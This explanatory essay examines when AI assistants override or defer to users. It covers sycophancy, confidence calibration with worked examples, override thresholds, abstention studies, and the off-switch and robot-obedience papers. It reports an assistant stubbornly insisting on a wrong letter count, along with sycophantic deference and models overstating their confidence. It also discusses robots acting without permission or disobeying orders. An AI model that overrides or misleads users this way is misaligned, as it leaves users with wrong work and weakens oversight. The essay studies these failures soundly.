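# Overconfidence in AI assistants that override their users

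## Overriding, deferring and calibration

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude questions, and increasingly give them tasks such as editing files, sending email and booking travel. An assistant *overrides* the user when it sticks to its own answer over the user's, or acts against the user's instructions, because it judges that it knows better. It *defers* when it accepts the user's answer or follows the instruction even though it disagrees. Whether an override helps or harms depends on whether the assistant or the user is right, so an assistant that overestimates how often it is right will override in cases where it should have deferred.

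A video that circulated in September 2026 gives a small example. A content creator who goes by "Husk" asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the assistant answered three, and still counted three after spelling the word aloud correctly. The user repeatedly gave the right answer, four, but the assistant was still saying three when the exchange ended. An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. Landymore adds that this model can pass a question to a stronger one but had not done so in the video.

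The assistant held to its answer. It could instead have given way and said four, asked the user to go through the letters together, or sent the question to the stronger model. If the user had also wanted an answer key for a spelling worksheet, with "four" as the answer, the assistant could have stated its disagreement and written "four" as told, or written "three" on its own authority. Giving way and complying under protest are both deference. Asking postpones the decision or hands it back. Holding to the answer is an override in words, and writing "three" in the key is an override in action.

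Some refusals only look like overrides. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a developer sets up an assistant as a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions (OpenAI, 2025). A pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The assistant should keep giving hints because the developer's instruction outranks the pupil's, not because it judges that it knows better.

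### In words and in action

When an assistant overrides a user only in what it says, the user still has everything they had before. Husk still had his own count, could look at the word, and lost perhaps a minute. If the assistant acts on its own view instead, it changes something outside the conversation, and the user may not find out until other people have relied on the change, as the pupils did when they completed the worksheet. In a longer task, the assistant's later steps build on the altered one, so the user has to undo those too. Some acts cannot be undone at all, such as sending a message, making a payment, or deleting a file with no backup.

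The Model Spec includes a case of this kind, in which a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. In the reply that OpenAI recommends, the assistant points out that mistakes would be hard to reverse, offers to show the list first and to archive instead of deleting, and waits for an answer. Archiving the mail without telling the user would also have been an override, but a less harmful one, since the user could still have deleted it later. So the harm from an override in action depends a good deal on how reversible the act is and whether the user learns of it.

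An assistant can cause harm through advice alone. A patient it talks out of the correct dose may suffer more than a user whose inbox it tidies too aggressively. But the patient still has to decide to follow the advice, which leaves at least one more chance to catch the error.

OpenAI's published position leans towards deference because, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. A new edition replaced it in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need more judgment in situations that their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in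 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* limit that judgment. An assistant may point out that the user might regret an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually want as a choice the user has already made.

### Sycophancy and the obvious remedy

*Sycophancy* is a better-known fault than stubbornness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a model's habit of endorsing the view that a user states or hints at, even when the facts or good judgment go against it. A common explanation is that it comes from *post-training*, which follows the pre-training that teaches a model to predict the next word of arbitrary text. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they typically ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and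 adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This last procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters somewhat prefer to hear that they are right, the reward model picks up the preference and the adjustment strengthens it. The paper shows mathematically that, when the adjustment is slight, sycophancy grows if, on questions where the user is mistaken, answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

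Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

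Researchers disagree about how much preference ratings are to blame for assistants' tendency to defer to users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most of the tendency is already present before developers use any ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace it to two stages. In their account, models learn in pre-training to defer to a claim contained in the question, and in post-training to drop an answer when the user objects.

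When an assistant gives way to a user, it abandons a right answer if it had one, but corrects an error if the user was right. Training that penalised every change of answer would therefore reduce flattery but make assistants insist on wrong answers more often. It is more sensible to train them to hold firm when confident and give way when not, but the success of this approach depends on how well their confidence predicts their accuracy. The 2025 Model Spec ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a confident wrong answer below everything else, including no answer. An assistant whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy will often give confident wrong answers when it tries to give confident right ones.

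### Where the confidence comes from

"The assistant's confidence" can refer to at least four different measurements.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is *stated confidence*, the probability of being right that it gives in words or numbers when asked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a question and its earlier answer, then chooses one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. Other researchers ask for a number. People rarely see one in ordinary use, and the 2025 Model Spec instructed assistants to avoid percentages unless asked and to say "I think" or "I'm not sure" instead. The model also generates a number like "90%" by the same process as the answer, and that process doesn't guarantee that the number is informative.

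Another measurement uses the model's *token probabilities* instead of the text it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, Yao and colleagues take the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the answer is due and rescale them to add up to one. If A then has 0.6 and B has 0.2, the ratio is three to one, and the logarithm of that ratio is their measure of how strongly the model favours A over a user's suggestion of B.

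For longer answers, the token probabilities need to be averaged. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of all n tokens and takes the nth root. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root is about 0.71. Without the root, long answers would look doubtful just because they are long. The same paper describes a hybrid called P(True), in which the model grades its own answer 1 or 0 and the probability of the token "1" is used as the confidence. Raw token probabilities have the weakness that they depend on wording, so a model that is certain of a number may still split its probability between "four" and "4". They may also be unavailable to people outside the company that runs the model, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out.

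*Agreement among repeated samples* needs no such access. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model is asked a question ten times and answers "three" eight times, its confidence in "three" is taken to be 80%. The method assumes that a confident model should give stable answers, but a model can also repeat the same error every time, and that error then gets a confidence of 100%. Agreement can also be combined with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the majority answer among several samples, then averages the confidence that the model stated in the samples that gave that answer.

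*Behavioural confidence* is the confidence that a model's conduct implies. Someone who stakes nine pounds to win one is acting as if at least 90% sure, whatever they say when asked. An assistant's confidence can be inferred in the same way when it deletes files without checking or keeps its answer through five objections. *Nudgeability* (2026) measures behavioural confidence by giving models a choice between answering a question and delegating it. The voice assistant in the video faced much the same choice and did not delegate. This measure is the most directly relevant to overrides, because an override is itself conduct, but it is also the hardest to express as a percentage.

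The four can disagree. If Husk had asked, the voice assistant might have put its chance of being right at 60% and still kept insisting.

### Calibration, worked by hand

A model's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls below. Calibration and overconfidence both describe a set of answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence shows little, because one in ten such answers should be wrong.

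Here are ten invented answers, with the confidence that an assistant stated for each.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 90% | right |
| 3 | 90% | right |
| 4 | 90% | wrong |
| 5 | 70% | right |
| 6 | 70% | right |
| 7 | 70% | wrong |
| 8 | 70% | wrong |
| 9 | 40% | right |
| 10 | 40% | wrong |

The assistant's confidence averages 72% across the ten answers. Six are right, so its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

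That average lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, does not. To compute it, sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore the sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

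At 90% confidence the assistant was right three times in four, a gap of 15 points. At 70% it was right half the time, a gap of 20. At 40% it was also right half the time, a gap of 10 in the other direction. Weighted by their shares of the ten answers (four, four and two tenths), the gaps give an ECE of 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 points. This exceeds the assistant's overconfidence because the gap at 40% is added instead of subtracted. An underconfident assistant could also have an ECE of 16, which is why *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence alongside it. The ECE also depends on the bins, and falls to 12 if all ten answers go into one.

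*Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither number measures. The usual score for it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

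Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. Each of the three right answers at 90% is above three wrong answers and tied with one, which gives 3.5 points each and 10.5 in total. Each of the two right answers at 70% is above one wrong answer, tied with two and below one, which gives 2 points each and 4 in total. The right answer at 40% is tied with one wrong answer and below three, which gives half a point. The total is 15 out of 24, or 0.625, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

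If a user had disputed all ten answers and the assistant had held firm wherever it stated 90%, it would have been right in three of those four disputes, or 75%. A different assistant that gave the same ten answers but stated 60% for every one would have an overconfidence of zero, an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would not help it decide which answers to give up, because it would be the same for the four wrong answers as for the six right ones.

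## The rule of deferring less as reliability rises

An assistant that always defers can be no more accurate than its user on questions where the user has a view. Suppose a user and an assistant answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and the user gets 800 right while the assistant gets 900 right. They finish with 800 right answers if the assistant always defers when they disagree, and 900 if it never does. That difference grows as the assistant improves, which is the argument for having it defer less as it becomes more reliable.

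Models already do better than human experts at some kinds of judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan machine-learning experiments, using eight research tasks in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test could only describe experiments, which a separate AI coder then ran, so the model's programming skill made no difference. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked through the same coder and had the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. For each task, the study compared how much computing time the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This ratio has doubled about every three months for leading models since December 2025. On these tasks, an expert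 who kept overruling Opus 5.5 about what to try next would probably have slowed the work down.

The tasks suited the models, since each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An assistant that works this way could plan well and still misjudge how far its evidence supports its view over a user's.

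Other tests of research judgment favour people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher, though a score based on agreement would also penalise a model whose judgment was better than theirs. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote research proposals from the literature available in 2025. They matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The same assistant might therefore have better judgment than its user about how to run a study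 but worse judgment about whether the study is worth running, so a rule that ties deference to reliability needs a separate estimate for each kind of judgment.

### The override threshold

Being right more often than not is enough to justify an override only when a wrong override costs no more than a right one gains. Let G be what the user gains, compared with deference, if the assistant overrides and is right. Let L be what the user loses, again compared with deference, if it overrides and is wrong. If p is the chance that the assistant is right, given that the two disagree, an override is worth on average

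pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive only when

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the *override threshold*. If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and at 99 times as much it is 99%. An assistant tidying an inbox against instructions therefore needs much more confidence to delete messages than to archive them, because L is larger for a deletion. If a user resents being overruled even when the assistant is right, G is lower and L is higher, and both raise the threshold. Developers' published norms give further reason to defer to the user.

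The formula appeared earlier in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an item, as when a machine that reads handwritten postcodes passes a doubtful one to a clerk. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of later research, usually assigns no penalty to a correct classification, a penalty of 1 to an error, and a penalty of c, between 0 and 1, to a rejection. Classifying an item that has probability p of being right then carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should classify it when p is above 1 − c. Compared with rejection, a correct classification lowers the penalty by c and an error raises it by 1 − c. G is therefore c and L is 1 − c, so the override threshold, L/(G + L), is also 1 − c.

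Chow's rule requires knowing only whether a probability exceeds a threshold, not its exact value. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if c is 0.2, the machine needs to know only that p exceeds 0.8, and it would do the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. An assistant could likewise be badly calibrated at the top of the scale without making a wrong decision, as long as its errors never moved an estimate across the threshold. However, *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people rarely have in practice, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates contained significant errors.

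In Chow's rule, rejecting an item carries a fixed penalty, whereas the penalty for deferring to a user depends on whether the user is right. This doesn't change the formula for a yes/no question, because when two parties disagree, exactly one of them is right. On a question with many possible answers, both may be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another may do no harm. If so, the assistant should override when its own chance of being right, times G, exceeds the user's chance of being right, times L. For example, if the assistant gives its own date for a battle a 40% chance of being right and the user's date 10%, it should override whenever L is less than four times G, even though its own date is probably wrong.

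### The arithmetic of disagreement

The p in the formula is usually lower than the assistant's general accuracy, because a competent user's disagreement is evidence that the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, the user is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 yes/no questions, only the assistant is right 180 times (0.9 × 0.2) and only the user is right 80 times (0.1 × 0.8). The assistant is therefore right in 180 of their 260 disagreements, or 69%.

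Odds make the calculation quicker. The assistant's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the user's are 4 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.25 to 1, or 69% again. An override is worthwhile only if this quotient exceeds L/G. If L is four times G, the assistant's own odds must exceed 16 to 1, or an accuracy of about 94%.

The table gives the results of always overriding a user who is 80% accurate on 1,000 questions, for four levels of the assistant's accuracy. The last two columns show the total gain or loss compared with always deferring.

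| Assistant's accuracy | Disagreements | Assistant right | User right | Share won by assistant | Total if L = G | Total if L = 4G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 350 | 150 | 200 | 43% | −50G | −650G |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 0 | −480G |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 | 69% | +100G | −140G |
| 95% | 230 | 190 | 40 | 83% | +150G | +30G |

An overconfident assistant acts on figures from the wrong row of the table. If it estimates its accuracy at 90% but is really 75% accurate, it expects to be right in 69% of disagreements and is right in only 43%. Overriding the user then lowers the number of right answers from 800 to 750, so the user would have done better with an assistant that always deferred. Smaller overestimates do similar damage when mistakes are more serious. If L is four times G, an assistant that estimates its accuracy at 95% expects a net gain of 30G from overriding. If its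 accuracy is really 90%, it loses 140G.

People and models often fail on the same questions, because some questions are harder or because both have picked up the same misconception. If their errors were independent, the 90% assistant and the 80% user would both be wrong on 2% of questions. If both are wrong on 5%, they disagree on only 200 questions in 1,000, and the assistant is right in 75% of those disagreements. If both are wrong on 10%, the user shares every one of the assistant's errors, and the assistant is right in all 100 disagreements.

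Shared errors thus strengthen the case for overriding when the assistant is more accurate than the user, and weaken it when the user is more accurate. They also make it more harmful to misjudge which of the two is more accurate. If both are wrong together on 10% of questions, an assistant that estimates its accuracy at 90% would expect to be right in every disagreement. If its accuracy is really 75%, it is right in 40% of them.

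The accuracy figures are averages too, and an average can mislead in a particular dispute. Users may be right 95% of the time instead of 80% on questions they have just checked, as Husk had by counting the letters himself. An assistant with 90% accuracy would then be right in only 32% of their disagreements. The assistant can also improve on its own average by using its confidence in the particular answer, but the answers that clear the threshold will include a disproportionate number whose accuracy it has overestimated.

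### Whether models apply a threshold

An assistant with a good estimate of p still has to act on it. Researchers have tested this mainly with abstention, where a model can answer or decline and no user disagrees with it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose a stated number of points, ranging from 0.1 to 100, and declining would score zero. In the notation above, G is 1 and L is the penalty, so with a penalty of 10 a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never declined, however high the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding made hardly any difference.

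Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. On a set of very hard academic questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models' stated confidence therefore held useful information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. But every model still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Applying the threshold to accurate probabilities could not lose points on average, so the stated confidence must also have been too high.

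In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of a threshold from the effect of wording. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, and their choices still barely responded to the threshold. A developer who saw only the 91% figure might have mistaken these models for cautious ones.

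Larger models respond more to the threshold. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Qwen 80B received no instruction about when to abstain, but it became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below 67.5%. By the formula, that is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about twice what a right one gains. When the researchers gave it other thresholds, it took them into account but gave too much weight to its own confidence, so one extra point of confidence offset about 1.5 points of threshold.

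Training on the threshold may help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that depends on the threshold. At 85%, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one −0.85 and an abstention 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 85%. According to the paper, such a score rewards a model for acting on its true probability of success but does not ensure that the model estimates that probability accurately.

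### When a robot should disobey

The questions so far had right answers that did not depend on the user. Many instructions, however, express what the user wants, which the user generally knows better than the assistant. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a machine should ever disobey such an instruction. In the paper, "robot" means any autonomous system, and the example here is a travel assistant.

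In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Every action has features, such as the speed and price of a train, and the person gives each feature a weight. An action's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The robot and the person both aim for the action with the highest value, but only the person knows the weights. The person sometimes orders the wrong action, though mistakes that lose more value are less likely. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

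Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that follows every order. They defined *obedience* as the probability that a robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it gains on average compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive one.

A robot with a correct model gains by disobeying because it can use past orders to catch a mistake in the present one. If a traveller has chosen the faster train in 49 bookings out of 50 and now orders a slower one at the same price, they have probably pressed the wrong button. The best possible robot, which averages over all the weights the person might have given their orders, provably never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational, in which case it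 always obeys. As the robot learns the weights, it increasingly follows only the orders that are the best available. It can eventually gain more with a more error-prone person, but this takes longer because that person's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

These results depend on the robot having the right list of features. In simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with features missing obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

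Suppose the traveller sometimes pays more for a slower train because it is quiet, and the robot's list contains only speed and price. The robot could explain an order for such a train by assuming that the traveller likes slow, expensive trains, but their other bookings contradict this. The robot therefore concludes that the traveller made a mistake and books the fast, noisy train. More bookings will not correct this error, because no weighting of speed and price can represent a wish for quiet. Extra features, by contrast, give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, and so more reasons to follow it.

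In some cases the robot cannot obey an order. Milli and colleagues describe three actions whose two features have the values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action is always worth zero, and one of the others is worth more unless the weights on the two features sum to zero. A robot that knows only these features will never follow an order to take the middle action, even if the person has an excellent reason that the robot's model leaves out.

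The paper's test for missing features uses such failures. It applies to robots that estimate the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable. After a single order, some set of weights will nearly always make that order the best action, so a robot with the right features should follow almost any first order it receives. A robot with too few features will more often receive orders that are not the best action under any set of weights.

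The robot begins by obeying every order for a period, which lasted ten rounds in the simulations. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. If it would have obeyed nearly every time, it starts to act on its own estimates when the period ends. If not, its model probably lacks something that the person cares about, and it keeps obeying. The robot with this test did better than the same robot without it when its model was missing features, and equally well when none were missing.

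An assistant could run a similar trial by following instructions while recording what it would have done instead, so its mistakes wouldn't affect the user. The test is hard to transfer to a language model because it looks for one kind of error in a simulated person whose weights never change, and a language model has no explicit list of features to check. It also relies on a property of maximum likelihood that the theoretically best robot lacks. Another reason to prefer maximum likelihood is that the robot acts the same way whatever it assumes about how often the person errs, whereas the best robot can go wrong if that assumption is wrong. The paper concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

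### The off-switch game

Milli and colleagues' robot could only obey or disobey. An earlier paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), lets the robot ask first. The robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields zero, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about U. The person knows U but cannot simply write their preferences down for the robot.

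A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking therefore keeps all the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Its advantage over the robot's best decision on its own is

gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If the robot expects the action to be good on balance, it would otherwise have acted, and the gain equals the average harm that the person's veto prevents.

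Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the robot gives the action a 31% chance of being harmful, and the gain from asking is about 0.40. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and the gain is about 0.004. The robot expects the same benefit from the action in both cases, but reducing its uncertainty to a quarter reduces the gain from asking to about one-ninetieth, and certainty would reduce it to zero.

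Asking carries no penalty in the game, so the robot should ask even when it gains only 0.004. Outside the game, a question takes up the user's time. If each question lowered the payoff by 0.01, the robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 would act without asking. If its evidence actually justified a standard deviation of 2, it would avoid that 0.01 loss but miss a gain of 0.40. An assistant can therefore do harm by overestimating its certainty, even when its best guess is correct on average.

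Later authors have relaxed other assumptions of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same results with robots that learn people's preferences through real machine-learning models. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which operating system version the computer runs. The assistant does not know this, but can see whether the deletion code is old or new. Old code works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0 without crashing it, while new code works on version 2.0 but crashes version 1.0.

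If the assistant always asks, a user who cannot see the code should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code can do little harm and asking about it would lead users of version 1.0 to refuse code that works for them. This is a sound argument for acting without asking, but only if the assistant cannot say what kind of code it has. Garber and colleagues proved that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, a rational user can make every decision without loss. An assistant that can explain itself in a sentence therefore has much less excuse for acting without permission.

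One objection to the off-switch game is that real people are not rational, and may veto a good action or approve a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They extend the game to a person who errs at random, often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. The robot's gain from asking this person is one quantity minus another. The first increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's true value. The second is the loss the person's interventions would cause if they were unrelated to that value. Asking remains the best choice if the robot is uncertain enough and the person reliable enough, but a robot that is certain of the action's value should ask only a person who never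 errs.

In a simpler model of error, whether a robot should ask a person before acting depends heavily on how certain the robot is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a fallible person as someone who makes the better choice with some probability and the worse choice otherwise. Suppose that this probability is the same for good and bad actions, and that asking takes no time or effort. If the robot's estimate of an action's value is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it should ask anyone who errs less than 22% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it should ask only someone who errs less than about once in 240 decisions. An overconfident robot could therefore correctly estimate that a person is 95% reliable and still wrongly conclude that they are not worth asking.

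Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives an imperfect signal of what the person wants, and varied how uncertain it was. More uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to ask, but past a certain point made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the signal justified. They warn that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

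## How far confidence exceeds accuracy

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The models' stated probabilities could also be well calibrated if the prompt asked for them suitably. These were mostly short questions of a familiar kind, each with a settled answer. Researchers have since tested models on harder questions and on tasks that take dozens of steps, and higher confidence still tends to go with higher accuracy. But models are often overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and when they predict whether they will complete a whole task, they have overestimated their chances by more than 50 percentage points.

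### Stated confidence in answers

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, and registered their main analyses in advance so that they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were ordinary chat models. On multiple-choice questions, each model wrote a short explanation and then gave a probability for every option, and the option with the highest probability counted as its answer. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

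Overconfidence of that size can determine whether overriding is worthwhile. If a user answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and makes errors independently of the assistant, an assistant with these averages would be right in 48% of their disagreements, although its confidence would imply 65%.

The 9-point average hides large differences between the tests. The figures below are averages over the 11 models, with differences computed before rounding.

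| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
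| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of questions. Weighting the six sets equally would give 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. Testing only reading comprehension would have made models appear underconfident.

The same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% confident on average on the logic puzzles but got only 42% right, while on the reading questions it was 84% confident on average and got 98% right. Its stated confidence alone would have given a user almost no warning that it was much less reliable on the puzzles.

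Underconfidence was also substantial in some of the strongest models. OpenAI's o3 solved 97% of the logic puzzles with an average confidence of 82%, and answered 98% of the reading questions correctly with an average confidence of 76%. An assistant like this would defer too often. Given the average figures for reading comprehension and the same user, who is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, an assistant would expect to be right in 53% of disagreements but would actually be right in 80%. If a wrong override did twice as much harm as a right one did good, the assistant would need to be at least 67% likely to be right to justify overriding, so it would defer when it should override.

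HaluEval is closer to an override than the other tests, because the model rates an answer that already exists. The model was told that each supplied answer was its own earlier answer, and it estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates averaged 96%, although only 52% of the answers were correct. Estimates from o3 averaged 54%.

Some of Michael and colleagues' choices may have affected their results. They kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, so that they could compare all the models on the same set. This reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" because they had no agreed way to score them, so the results leave out some of the doubt that the models expressed.

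Stated confidence is also coarse. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' estimates were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of the reasoning models'. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% would report both 98% and 99% as 100%, which matters when the override threshold is 99%, as it might be for deleting a file. Token probabilities are finer, but they tended to be higher than stated confidence and somewhat less well calibrated in the three models for which Michael and colleagues could compare the two. The comparison is partly unfair, because a model that has already written "the answer should be C" in its explanation will give the letter C a very high token probability.

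### LifeEval

Logic puzzles differ from reading questions in more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which uses one kind of question. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The tasks range from guessing within 20 years for a man of 80, which is almost certain to succeed, to guessing within one year for a newborn boy, which is very unlikely to.

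The true probability comes from US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. To die at 82, someone who is now 80 has to survive two years and die in the third. If the chances of dying at 80, 81 and 82 were 6%, 7% and 8%, the probability would be 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08, or about 7%. Adding these probabilities for every age within the allowed distance of the guess gives the chance that the guess is close enough. Each stated confidence can then be compared with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

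When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the harder task and underconfident on the easier one, a pattern called the *hard–easy effect* that psychologists have long found in people.

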